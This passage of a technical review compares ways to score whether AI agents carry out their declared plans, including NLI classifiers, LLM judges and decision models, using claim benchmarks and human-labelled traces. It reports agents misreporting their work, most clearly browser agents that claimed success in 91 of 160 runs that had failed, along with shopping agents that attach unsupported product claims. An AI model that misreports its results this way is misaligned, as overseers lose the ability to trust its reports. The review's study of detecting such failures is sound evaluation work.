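A default of 0 would be no better, because it would treat the absence of a plan as a failure to follow one. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem in their coding traces, which contain no explicit high-level plans, by not running the adherence judge on them. An evaluator can do the same for single runs by recording "not applicable" and reporting two numbers: the share of runs with a plan, and the average adherence in those runs. If p is known, the second number can be recovered from an existing report:

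a = (reported average − p) / (1 − p)

For agent X, this gives (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.60 again.

Missing scores can also distort the average. nous-judge returns no score if the agent's messages are empty, or if the judge's answer is malformed or outside the range from 0 to 1. If the judge tends to produce malformed answers on long traces, the average will mostly reflect short traces.

### Decision models

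A decision model takes a text and one or more questions with fixed answers, and returns probabilities instead of prose. The best-known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes its three kinds of question. A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice question returns a probability for each option, and a score question returns a position on a scale the user describes.

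In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), who founded Jev's developer, TypeSafe, claims that Jev matches existing LLMs on this kind of task, answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. He also writes that Jev can't hallucinate. This is true in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside the list, but Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* points out that it can still misclassify its input. For example, it could confidently answer "yes" when asked whether the agent reached the garbage can, even if the agent didn't.

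TypeSafe has not published its research on how Jev works. Hume (2026) sent Jev 10,000 queries and concluded in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that it reads probabilities directly from the model's internal representations. An ordinary LLM generates "90% confident" as text, and nothing guarantees that it will be right nine times in ten. Jev's probabilities may be better calibrated, but an evaluator should still check them on labelled traces, because a model can be well calibrated on spam and badly calibrated on plan units.

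Jev also gives no reasons. Willison calls this a step further towards black-box systems, although he notes that an LLM's stated reasons may be inaccurate. When he asked Jev "Good city?" about cities in the San Francisco Bay Area, it ranked Cupertino first and East Palo Alto last, without explanation. When Jev scores a plan unit, the evaluator can at least remove records from the trace one at a time and see which removals change the probability.

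DeepEval offers Jev in two ways. In its hybrid mode, an LLM extracts the task and the plan, and Jev rates adherence on five levels. In the mode without an LLM, Jev receives the trace and answers three questions:

- Did the agent carry out every planned step, explicitly and in the stated order? (weight 2)
- Did it take any major action outside the plan? (weight 1)
- How strictly did it follow the plan, on five levels from none to perfect? (weight 1)

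The score is the weighted mean of the three answers. The table below shows the scores for some simple, invented sets of answers, assuming that the five levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

| Run | Every step in order (×2) | Nothing outside the plan (×1) | Strictness (×1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato agent, microwave actions count as outside the plan | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Tomato agent, microwave actions do not count | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
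| Agent states a plan and stops | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent completes every unit but swaps two | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Agent completes every unit in order and adds a major action | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

An agent that does nothing can thus score higher than one that completes four of six units. A run with a single missing or misplaced step can't score above 0.5, which is also DeepEval's default passing threshold. This metric is much stricter about order and extra actions than Oota and colleagues' judge, so scores from the two are not comparable, although both are called plan adherence.

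Jev is also poorly suited to the first question. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe itself warns that version 1.13 doesn't count reliably, loses accuracy on questions that require several steps of inference, and drifts as irrelevant material accumulates. Checking every step of a plan, in order, against a long trace involves counting, multi-step inference, and accumulating irrelevant material.

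It is probably better to ask the judge one yes/no question per plan unit and count the answers in code. Tech Trenches reports some evidence for this from an engineer's tests of Jev. On a hand-built set of 130 shell commands, splitting one vague judgement into several questions and combining the answers in code cut false positives from 14.5 to 1.8 percent. The tests did not involve plans, and the engineer did not try the same set-up with a conventional classifier or an ordinary LLM, so the gain may have little to do with Jev.

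Jev evaluates each question independently (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026), so one action could count for both pick-ups in the pillow plan. With a choice question about which record shows each pick-up, the code could detect a record chosen twice.

Jev runs on TypeSafe's servers, but other decision models can run locally. Hackaday's *A New Type Of LLM On The Block* (2026) mentions Nimble, which works with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. AI Central's *The Decision Engine* lists several more, including GLiNER2.5-Decide, a 340-million-parameter encoder that Fastino Labs built to run on an ordinary processor. Like a local NLI classifier, such a model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, but it lets the evaluator choose the question.

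### Advantages over an NLI model

An LLM judge can usually read far more of the trace at once than an NLI model with a limit of 512 tokens. Many raw traces were still too long for the judges used by Jia and colleagues, who removed duplicated messages from the conversation history and kept each agent's system instructions and new messages. On these shortened traces, the adherence judge caught 89 percent of the 65 adherence errors that human annotators had marked in the test set. This shows that the approach is workable, but not that it is better than using an NLI model, because no NLI model was tested on the same set.

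A judge can also combine evidence from several records. If the tomato agent's last action returns "This is a hot tomato", a judge can connect that reply with the heat command just before it and conclude that B4 is complete. An NLI model that compares B4 with one record at a time can't do this unless the evaluator joins the records first. The judge can also work out what "that location" means in the pillow plan by reading the previous step.

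The clearest advantage of an LLM judge is perhaps in handling replanning. The search agent in Jia and colleagues' traces refines its plan every few steps. An NLI pipeline needs a program that detects each revision, writes new hypotheses and tests them only against the records that follow. A judge needs only an instruction to use the current plan, although it may still apply that instruction badly.

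### Known weaknesses

The same model can give very different results with different prompts. Jia and colleagues compared a generic prompt, a version with hand-written custom instructions and a version rewritten by an automatic optimizer. On the same research traces, the logical consistency judge caught 58, 84 and 89 percent of the known errors, respectively. The plan quality judge caught 33, 52 and 76 percent, though the test set contains only 14 errors of that kind.

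The custom prompts also tell the judge how the agent works, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference. A higher catch rate may also come with more false alarms. Another LLM decided whether each judge had caught an error. With identical prompts, human reviewers credited the tool calling judge with catching 97 percent of the errors, compared with only 79 percent for the LLM checker.

Long traces remain difficult even when they fit into the context window. Jia and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. AgentRewardBench found that LLM judges often overestimate success and miss important details in long, complex traces. TRAIL, which supplied the research traces, reported that the strongest models were only 11 percent accurate at finding and classifying errors. Newer models may do considerably better, but long traces are still a concern for decision models. Tom's Hardware reports that Jev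 accepts at most 64,000 tokens and that irrelevant information lowers its accuracy.

The score could also depend on whether the evaluator puts the plan before or after the trace, and whether they describe the best or worst grade first. Order shouldn't affect the score, since it doesn't change what the agent did. The evaluator can check this by scoring the same traces with each order and counting how many grades change. For multiple-choice questions, they can reverse the list of answers.

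The agent's own narration is a more serious risk, because it is hard to remove. An NLI pipeline can leave out everything the agent wrote about itself. An LLM judge must be given some of those messages, since they contain the plan and any revisions, but they may also contain reports such as "I put the tomato in the garbage can", which may be false. Oota and colleagues tell their judge not to credit mere mentions. The nous-judge prompt includes an instruction to compare stated intentions with actions, but nothing about false reports.

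The evaluator can reduce the risk by splitting the work between two LLM calls. The first reads the agent's messages, extracts the plan and its revisions, and records where in the trace each revision took effect. The second scores the agent using only that plan, the actions and the environment's replies, so the false report never reaches it. The first call can still make mistakes, especially by treating a report of a completed step as a new plan, so a person should compare some of the extracted plans with the original messages.

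## Controlled tests on claims and records with known labels

The most direct way to compare an NLI model with an LLM judge is to give both the same items and check their answers against known labels. Hardly anyone seems to have done this with plans. Most direct comparisons use claims instead, and the scorer judges whether a document supports a given sentence.

### MiniCheck and LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) combined ten datasets of claims into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, which has since grown to eleven. Human annotators labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Language models wrote most of the claims and nobody planted errors in them, so the mistakes are ones models make on their own. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, so a scorer that approves every claim gets 50 percent.

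The MiniCheck paper trained small models of the same name for this task. To make some of the training data, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support a claim only when read together. It then writes one document that contains both sentences and another that leaves one out. The first document supports the claim and the second usually doesn't, so the model being trained has to combine the two sentences and notice when one is missing. An agent's command and the environment's reply often form a similar pair. For example, it takes both the command "run the tests" and the reply "exit code 0" to show that the tests passed.

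| Scorer | Description | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | hosted LLM | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million parameters, new data plus some NLI data | 74.7 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | DeBERTa encoder, same training data | 72.6 |
| SummaC (simpler method) | sentence-by-sentence NLI | 67.9 |
| FT5-ANLI-L | same base model as MiniCheck-FT5, NLI data only | 61.4 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion parameters, NLI data only | 61.0 |

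MiniCheck-FT5 and FT5-ANLI-L have the same architecture and size, so the 13-point gap between them must come from the training data. The 11-billion-parameter model did no better, although it was trained on 1.7 million NLI examples. A general NLI model used as downloaded is unlikely to match MiniCheck, let alone an LLM.

At 2024 prices, checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much.

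Tang and colleagues also split each claim into simpler facts and checked them separately. This raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. Splitting a plan into units is still necessary to find which step is missing, but it may not make the scorer more accurate.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested newer models on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents it has looked up.) Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, scored 73.3 percent, and OpenAI's much larger Astra scored 73.8. Before the Astra run was corrected, Astra had scored 73.1, behind Jev. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims differed in only seven verdicts, but its score differed by 0.8 points, more than the gap between the two models.

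According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on another claim checker, Jev and Astra were statistically tied but made different errors. Two scorers with the same balanced accuracy can therefore suit different purposes. An evaluator who mainly wants to catch skipped steps learns more from the share of unsupported items a scorer catches than from its balanced accuracy.

The study by Do Rosario and Atef also included their own port of MiniCheck, partly to check that their set-up worked. The port scored 61.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 56.3 to 66.7, while the published figure is 75.0. They used claims from the development set rather than the test set, which would explain some difference, but probably not 13 points. The port or the set-up may well have a fault, so the study is poor evidence that a small local model performs worse than either of the others.

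### Errors in the labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four LLMs judged every claim. If at least one disagreed with the human label, three LLM judges examined its reasoning. If all three approved, two people reviewed the claim. They reviewed 344 claims and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The LLM was clearly wrong on only the other 68.

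About 16 percent of the sample had bad or ambiguous labels. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks because they had first filtered out many claims and balanced the labels.

After the labels were corrected and the ambiguous claims removed, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine scorers, even though its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) rose from 73.4 to 81.2. The macro F1 of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

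This method of finding errors probably favours LLMs. People only reviewed claims on which an LLM's verdict differed from the label, so a wrong label that matched all four LLMs' verdicts stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other LLMs may well give the same verdicts. The selection has a strong effect on the scores for the ambiguous claims, since a claim could only enter this group if an LLM's verdict differed from its label. On these claims, o1 got a macro F1 of only 9.4 against the original labels, where random guessing would get around 50. The new ranking shows that label errors can reorder scorers with similar results, but it is weaker evidence that LLMs are the better scorers.

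Their results by type of claim are probably more relevant to agents. The table gives macro F1 on the corrected labels, with o1 seeing nine worked examples in its prompt:

| Claims from | o1 | MiniCheck 7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Hover (evidence spread over several documents) | 85.3 | 74.9 |
| CoverBench (tables, JSON data and other complex formats) | 75.1 | 59.3 |

Agent traces often contain both kinds of evidence, so a small model that does almost as well as an LLM on news summaries could do much worse on traces. Training can close some of the gap. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without synthetic claims that require several steps of reasoning, and including these claims raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

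Other datasets have had worse problems. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42.5 percent of the validation items in FOLIO, a dataset for logical reasoning. The measured accuracy of LLMs rose by 11 to 23 percentage points after the corrections.

Labels for plan adherence are probably less reliable than labels for claims. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), two annotators agreed on 88 percent of 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.73, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.56. Chance agreement was almost the same for the two people who rated ALFWorld traces for Oota and colleagues, but their kappa was only 0.35. The comparison is rough, because the claim annotators were reviewing errors that an LLM had suggested, and the project removed 181 examples that they couldn't decide on.

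### Phantom Merge

*Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on agents. It studies shopping agents that look at several products, choose one and describe it in a final answer. A "phantom merge" is a claim about the chosen product that the agent's evidence about that product doesn't support. For example, a user asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent picks jacket A, whose page doesn't mention water, and reports that it is waterproof. The agent may have taken the property from jacket B or from the user's request. Claims that contradict the product's page also count.

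An agent can make such claims even when it chooses the right product. In a larger set of shopping runs, selected because they involve several products, 30 to 56 percent of successful runs contained at least one such claim, depending on the model.

The test set has 274 claims, 156 of them faulty, from 243 runs. The NLI scorer is a DeBERTa model. As their names suggest, one of the three LLM verifiers looks only at the chosen product (the "anchor"), one accepts support from any source, and one must cite evidence or drop the claim. TF-IDF is a much simpler classifier based on weighted word counts. Faulty claims are the positive class, and results are given as percentages.

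| Scorer | AUROC (95% interval) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-NLI | 82.9 (77.4–87.9) | 73.6 | 84.0 | 78.4 |
| Cite-or-drop LLM | 78.8 (73.5–83.8) | 83.1 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Source-agnostic LLM | 75.9 (70.6–81.2) | 88.3 | 62.8 | 73.4 |
| Anchor-only LLM | 71.9 (66.4–77.4) | 83.6 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| TF-IDF | 77.9 (71.7–83.3) | 56.9 | 100.0 | 72.6 |

DeBERTa has the highest AUROC of the five, and the cite-or-drop LLM has the highest F1. Converting the results back into counts shows that DeBERTa caught 131 of the 156 faulty claims but also flagged 47 of the 118 correct ones, while the LLM caught 123 faulty claims and flagged 25 correct ones.

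**Why AUROC favours DeBERTa.** Yes-or-no verdicts produce a very crude ranking in which many pairs are tied, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If R is the share of faulty claims flagged and F is the share of correct claims flagged, then for yes-or-no verdicts:

AUROC = R(1 − F) + ½[RF + (1 − R)(1 − F)] = (R + 1 − F) / 2

For the cite-or-drop LLM, R is 0.788 and F is 0.212, so the formula gives 0.788, which equals its reported AUROC. The formula also reproduces the reported AUROCs of the other two LLM verifiers, so all three evidently gave only yes-or-no verdicts. DeBERTa gave graded scores. If those scores are converted to yes or no at the paper's threshold, the formula gives (0.840 + 0.602) / 2, or 0.721, well below the cite-or-drop LLM's 0.788. An LLM asked for a probability or a score from 0 to 10 might also have reached a higher AUROC.

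**F1 may understate DeBERTa's performance.** Zhu and colleagues flagged a claim when its risk score was above 0.05. They had chosen this threshold for one of their own detectors and did not retune it for the outside methods. A higher threshold would have reduced DeBERTa's false alarms but made it miss more faulty claims. If DeBERTa had raised ten fewer false alarms and caught the same number of faulty claims, its F1 would have equalled the LLM's.

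A scorer that flags every item also gets a high F1 when most items are positive. At a threshold of 0.05, TF-IDF flagged all 274 claims, so its recall was perfect and its precision was 56.9 percent, the share of claims that were faulty. Its F1 was 72.6, higher than that of the anchor-only LLM, which did distinguish between claims.

The share of faulty items also affects the comparison between DeBERTa and the LLM. If only 10 percent of claims were faulty and both scorers kept the same R and F, precision would drop to about 19 percent for DeBERTa and 29 percent for the LLM, and their F1 scores would be about 31 and 43. The LLM's F1 lead would grow from 2.5 points to about 12, because most of the claims flagged as faulty would be false alarms.

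Zhu and colleagues calculated the intervals by randomly resampling the runs 2,000 times and recalculating each score. They resampled whole runs because claims from the same run aren't independent. DeBERTa's interval overlaps with the cite-or-drop LLM's between 77.4 and 83.8, so these figures don't establish that DeBERTa ranks claims better.

The overlapping intervals don't establish that the two are equally good either. Both scored the same claims, so a new sample with many easy claims would probably raise both scores. An interval for the difference could therefore be much narrower than the separate intervals suggest. The paper includes a paired test of two versions of its own method, but not of DeBERTa against an LLM. The intervals for DeBERTa and the anchor-only LLM meet only at 77.4, so that difference is probably real.

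People labelled each claim by comparing it with the user's request, the evidence about the chosen product and the evidence about the other products. All 274 test claims then had an additional manual review, but the paper gives no agreement statistic for them, so we can't tell how many labels another careful reader would dispute. DeBERTa and the best LLM differ by only 14 correct decisions out of 274, so a handful of debatable labels could noticeably change the gap.

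The best detector in the paper, with an AUROC of 96.2, uses the agent's internal state just before the agent writes the claimed value, rather than an NLI model or an LLM judge. It had an advantage because it was trained on labelled claims from the same kind of shopping task. It also requires access to the agent's internals, which providers of hosted models usually don't give.

### Word overlap

An NLI model that mistakes shared words for entailment would be bad at judging whether an agent carried out its plan. "The agent put the tomato in the microwave" and "The agent took the tomato out of the microwave" have nearly the same words but describe opposite actions.

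*Phantom Merge* offers some indirect evidence that DeBERTa does more than match words. Besides DeBERTa and the LLMs, Zhu and colleagues tested simple lexical verifiers as controls. The best of these caught 71 percent of the faulty claims and wrongly flagged 40 percent of the correct ones. DeBERTa also flagged 40 percent of the correct claims but caught 84 percent of the faulty ones, about 20 more claims. Still, matching words was enough to catch most of the faulty claims.

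TF-IDF does not represent meaning, but its AUROC of 77.9 is practically level with that of the best LLM verifier, so the wording of the claims must reveal a good deal about their labels. Part of the reason could be that 181 of the test claims share a phrase template with the training data, but TF-IDF still reached 75.6 (interval 64.5 to 85.5) on the other 93. An AUROC of around 80 on this set may therefore overstate how well a scorer handles meaning.

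For plans, an evaluator can test word overlap directly with pairs that use the same objects in different roles or directions:

| Record | Plan unit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took the tomato out of the microwave. | The agent put the tomato in the microwave. | not shown |
| The agent moved the lamp from the desk to the shelf. | The agent moved the lamp from the shelf to the desk. | not shown |
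| The agent tried to heat the tomato. Nothing happened. | The agent heated the tomato. | not shown |
| The agent warmed the tomato with the microwave. | The agent heated the tomato. | carried out |

Without the last pair, a scorer that rejects everything would look perfect. The report should give the false-match rate on the first three kinds separately, since errors on a few dozen such pairs would barely change an average over thousands of easy ones.

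### Supported claims and completed steps

To check either a claim or a plan, the scorer must detect when evidence is missing and must not count evidence about one thing as evidence for another. Counting the tomato found on the countertop as evidence that the agent followed its abandoned fridge path is much the same mistake as counting jacket B's fabric as evidence for a claim about jacket A.

But a sensible rule for claims can fail on plans, as the contradiction formula of Golovneva and colleagues does, because an agent's actions change its environment. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a checker that uses a DeBERTa NLI model and calculates:

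score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

The two probabilities may come from different passages. In a document, a passage that contradicts the claim is a good reason for doubt, but in a trace it may only record a failed attempt that came before a success. In the tomato trace, suppose the successful heating at action 19 entails "The agent heated the tomato" with probability 0.98, and the failed attempt at action 9 contradicts it with probability 0.90. The step would score only 0.08, although the agent completed it on the second try.

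A claim can also be true without the agent having done anything. "The door is open" has support if the door was open from the start, but this doesn't show that the agent carried out the step "open the door". A benchmark of separate claims contains no declared order and no revised plans, so it can't test whether a scorer handles either. DeBERTa's AUROC on shopping claims is a reason to include a local NLI model in a test on plans, but it doesn't predict the result of that test.

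### Errors from the text parser

A program or model has to identify what the agent said it would do before it can score the plan. Mistakes at this stage can look like failures by the agent. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured this with agents that play Texas Hold'em poker. The agents reasoned in writing, stated a decision (fold, check, call or raise) and then acted. Wang extracted the stated decision with two parsers. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read a line with the tag "DECISION:" followed by the action.

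| Model | Mismatch, free-text parser | Decisions it could read | Mismatch, tag parser | Decisions it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (20.7–33.1) | 51% | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0–26.6) | 76% | 1.8% (0.9–3.5) | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% (0.9–2.2) | 62% |

The free-text parser fails because players discuss options they don't choose. If an agent writes "I should raise, although some players would say it's best to call" and then raises, the parser takes the last match, "call", and reports a mismatch.

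The Flash-Lite figures are the better comparison because both rates seem to come from the same 441 decisions, judging by the widths of the intervals. Haiku's rates seem to come from two runs with different prompts, one with about 200 readable decisions and the other with about 1,900. For Flash-Lite, the free-text parser reported roughly 74 mismatches, but only about eight appear in the tags. If the tags are correct, at least 66 of the 74 reported mismatches, or nearly nine in ten, were false.

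The same could easily happen with plans. An agent that writes "I could check the sink first, but I'll go to the countertop" has not planned to check the sink. If a parser or an LLM extracts checking the sink as a plan unit, the agent will look unfaithful, and an NLI model or judge that sees only the extracted units can't correct the error. Asking the agent to number its steps under a fixed heading is safer. But this method can still fail, as 38 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses had no readable tag. If those responses mostly involved difficult decisions, the rate of 1.4 percent would be too low.

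Wang also found a failure that comparing decisions with actions does not detect. In one set-up, Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule and a decision. In one example, it estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but it decided to call. The agent's decision broke its own rule and also differed from the reference action in 218 of 1,928 cases (11.3 percent). The agent was too cautious in all but about one of these.

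If the rule counts as part of the declared plan, the agent didn't follow its plan in these cases, even though it did what it had just decided. Simple arithmetic is enough to detect the error. A program should check any numerical condition in a plan, because it compares numbers such as 0.42 and 0.217 more reliably than an NLI model or an LLM does.

### Damaging a correct trace

Human labels are expensive, and a cheaper way to get known labels is to damage a correct record. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) does this with written answers. A program shortens an answer, shuffles its sentences, changes its numbers, removes names, or pads it with repeated sentences. The judge then compares the original with the damaged version and picks the better one. It does this twice for each pair, with the order reversed the second time.

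KC tested one small local judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, with ten original answers in each of four languages. In English, the judge chose the original 81.5 percent of the time, but it gave the same verdict after the order was reversed in only 63 percent of pairs. In Swahili, the figures were 66 and 48 percent. The judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. These results show that such faults exist in one small judge, but with so few original answers, they provide little evidence of how common the faults are.

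*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage an agent's trace, but reports no results for them. Several would suit a test of plan scoring well:

| Change to a correct trace | What a plan scorer should do |
|---|---|
| remove an intermediate step | mark the unit for that step as not carried out |
| cut the trace off halfway | mark the later units as not carried out |
| replace a tool with the wrong one | reject the unit, unless the plan allows another tool |
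| change an argument, such as the object or the date | reject the unit if the argument matters to it |
| add repeated steps | leave adherence unchanged |

*BabelJudge* compares two traces to find which is better, but the better trace doesn't always follow its plan more closely. For example, pointless repeated steps make a trace worse but don't change its plan adherence under Oota and colleagues' rules. The evaluator should therefore score each trace separately and compare the affected unit's score before and after the change.

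The damage must also remove any later evidence that the step happened. If a program deletes the command that heats the tomato but leaves the later reply "This is a hot tomato", a good judge may reasonably score the heating as carried out, which makes the label "not carried out" doubtful. In a simulation such as ALFWorld, it's better to rerun the remaining actions without the heating so that the environment produces consistent replies. Tang and colleagues dealt with a related problem when removing sentences from documents by using GPT-4 to check that the remaining facts no longer supported the claim.

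Artificial damage to a trace, such as a deleted step, is probably easier to notice than many real failures. Agents rarely skip a step outright. They usually try it, get an unclear error message, do something similar and carry on. Damaged traces are most useful for ruling out clearly unsuitable scorers, since a scorer that misses a deleted step is unlikely to do well on harder cases.

### Checking the final state

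The agent's own report is the easiest label to get, but a test with browser agents suggests that it can be worthless. A developer gave two models four simple tasks on web pages, such as logging in or deleting elements until one was left, and ran each model 20 times on each task. A program then checked the agent's report against the state of the page, using a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and not shown to the agent.

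In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success although the page showed that it had failed. It never reported a failure, and five runs ended without a conclusion because it ran out of steps. A judge that saw only the agent's reports would have seen no failures.

One person did this work, and nobody has replicated it. All 91 false reports come from three of the four tasks, so the overall rate is weak evidence about other tasks. Agents can also report a failure if it is obvious enough. When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, one of the two models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

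The final state still doesn't show whether the agent followed its plan. In other runs of the login task, a third model, which its host has since withdrawn, sometimes logged in, took the "Logout" link as proof that it had succeeded, and then clicked that link. It reported a successful login while logged out. If its plan had been to enter the username, enter the password and click "Login", its adherence would be 1, because it would have completed all three units before logging out.

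## Agent traces labelled by human raters

Someone has to read an ordinary trace to label it, whereas the evaluator already knows the right answer when a program has deleted a step from the trace. Careful readers often disagree, so interpreting a scorer's agreement with people also requires knowing how well people agree with each other on the same question.

### Two readers and 100 household traces

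Of the studies with human labels, the one by Oota and colleagues comes closest to testing whether agents carried out their plans. They sampled 100 Plan+ReAct traces from ALFWorld, spread across the three models and the verdicts of their rule-based program. Two people independently judged whether the actions in each trace preserved the structure of the declared plan, and agreed on 71 traces (kappa 0.35).

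The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Agreement between the two people varied by model, with a kappa of 0.42 on Gemma's traces, 0.37 on DeepSeek's and 0.19 on Qwen's. The sample had only 18 Qwen traces, so the low value could easily be due to chance.

Some traces are easy to judge. One printed plan has six units: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The agent does this in seven actions, and the only extra one is a visit to a second countertop.

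The pillow trace is harder to judge because the agent tries to take the second pillow before putting the first on the sofa. One reader may count this as breaking the declared order, while another may ignore the attempt because it apparently failed and the agent then completed the units in that order. Asking whether the agent "preserved the structure" doesn't settle which reader is right.

The two readers checked only the rule-based program. Oota and colleagues also used an LLM judge for plan adherence, but they report no comparison between its grades and human grades. Gemma judged the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, and DeepSeek judged the Gemma runs, so no model judged its own traces. This removes one source of bias but doesn't show that the grades are right.

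The existing human labels can't fill the gap either, because they concern the plan's structure, not how many of its units the agent completed.

### Why a kappa of 0.35 is not a ceiling

The program disagreed with each person about as much as the two people disagreed with each other, but another scorer could still do much better.

On 29 traces the two people gave opposite answers, so any yes-or-no scorer must agree with exactly one of them. Let c be the number of the other 71 traces on which the scorer matches both people. Its average agreement with a person is then:

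average agreement = (c + 29/2) / 100

A scorer that matched both people on all 71 would have an average agreement of 85.5 percent. Its kappa would be about 0.7, twice the kappa between the two people.

Oota and colleagues report only kappas for the program, so the other figures here are estimates. Chance agreement between the two people was about 0.55. If the program's chance agreement with each of them was between 0.50 and 0.55, its kappas imply an average agreement of 66 to 70 percent. That makes c about 52 to 55, so the program contradicted both people on roughly 16 to 19 traces.

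The program is probably wrong on most of the plans where it disagrees with both people, although two people can overlook the same swapped step. The published figures don't show whether it mostly failed plans that both people thought intact or passed plans that both thought broken. Oota and colleagues take the similar kappas as a sign that the program has no systematic bias, but a program that is too strict would also disagree with both people to about the same extent, and so produce similar kappas.

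### How many plans survived

The direction of the errors matters because the paper's main result depends on this program. The table gives the percentage of Plan+ReAct traces that the program counted as preserving the declared structure. Mind2Web and WebArena are sets of website tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of software bugs to fix.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
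|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, but the lowest value in the table is Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench, so the range should start at 12. The WebArena figures are also inconsistent: the text gives rates of 65.6 to 69.1 percent for plans averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, while the table gives rates of 42.2 to 67.9 percent and averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps.

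The human check covered only ALFWorld, so the 12.1 percent figure has no human validation. The program uses different matching rules for each benchmark, so its agreement with people on "take the mug" is little evidence of how well it matches a planned code change to a series of file edits.

If the program's error rates were known, one could correct the reported shares:

true share = (reported share − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

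The true share of intact plans behind Gemma's 21.5 percent on ALFWorld depends on the program's error rates. If the program wrongly passes 10 percent of broken plans and wrongly fails 10 percent of intact ones, the true share is about 14 percent. If it wrongly passes 5 percent of broken plans and wrongly fails 30 percent of intact ones, the true share is about 25 percent. These error rates are invented, but neither pair is far-fetched for a program whose verdict differs from both readers' on 16 or more traces out of 100.

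The program failed all of Gemma's ALFWorld plans with eight or more units, so any mistake it made on them was to fail a plan that the agent had carried out. Such mistakes become more likely as plans get longer, because a single missed match fails the whole plan. If the program overlooks 5 percent of completed units, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 19 percent of perfectly executed four-unit plans and 34 percent of eight-unit ones.

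Occasional missed matches probably explain only a small part of the decline with length, because the drop from plans of four or five units to plans of six or seven is far steeper than they would cause.

### Adherence grades from a person and a judge

Jia and colleagues compared an LLM's plan adherence grades with human ones. For each of their research traces, one annotator graded every dimension of the GPA framework from 0 to 3, and a second person verified the grades. The table shows how well the LLM judges matched the human grades on the test set of 59 traces.

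| Judge | Same level, with 1 and 2 merged | Within one grade | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | 86.4% | 98.3% | 0.917 |
| Logical consistency | 88.1% | 98.3% | 0.764 |
| Tool selection | 86.8% | 96.2% | 0.895 |
| Tool calling | 72.5% | 94.1% | 0.706 |
| Plan quality | 69.5% | 96.6% | 0.672 |
| Execution efficiency | 35.6% | 94.9% | 0.623 |

The adherence judge has the highest correlation of the six. It gave 51 of the 59 traces the same level as the human rater, and its results on the 58 development traces were similar (86.2 percent agreement, a correlation of 0.869). This is the best evidence so far that an LLM can grade plan adherence roughly as a person would.

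The "within one grade" column is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. A judge that gave every trace a 2 would be within one grade of the person on every trace except those the person graded 0. For execution efficiency, the judge was within one grade of the person on 56 traces but gave the same grade on only 21. Jia and colleagues suspect that this judge took off points for errors unrelated to efficiency.

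Correlation would not show a constant error of that kind, since a judge that always graded exactly one point below the person would have a correlation of 1. The merged levels are the strictest of the three measures, but many partly completed plans fall in the merged middle level.

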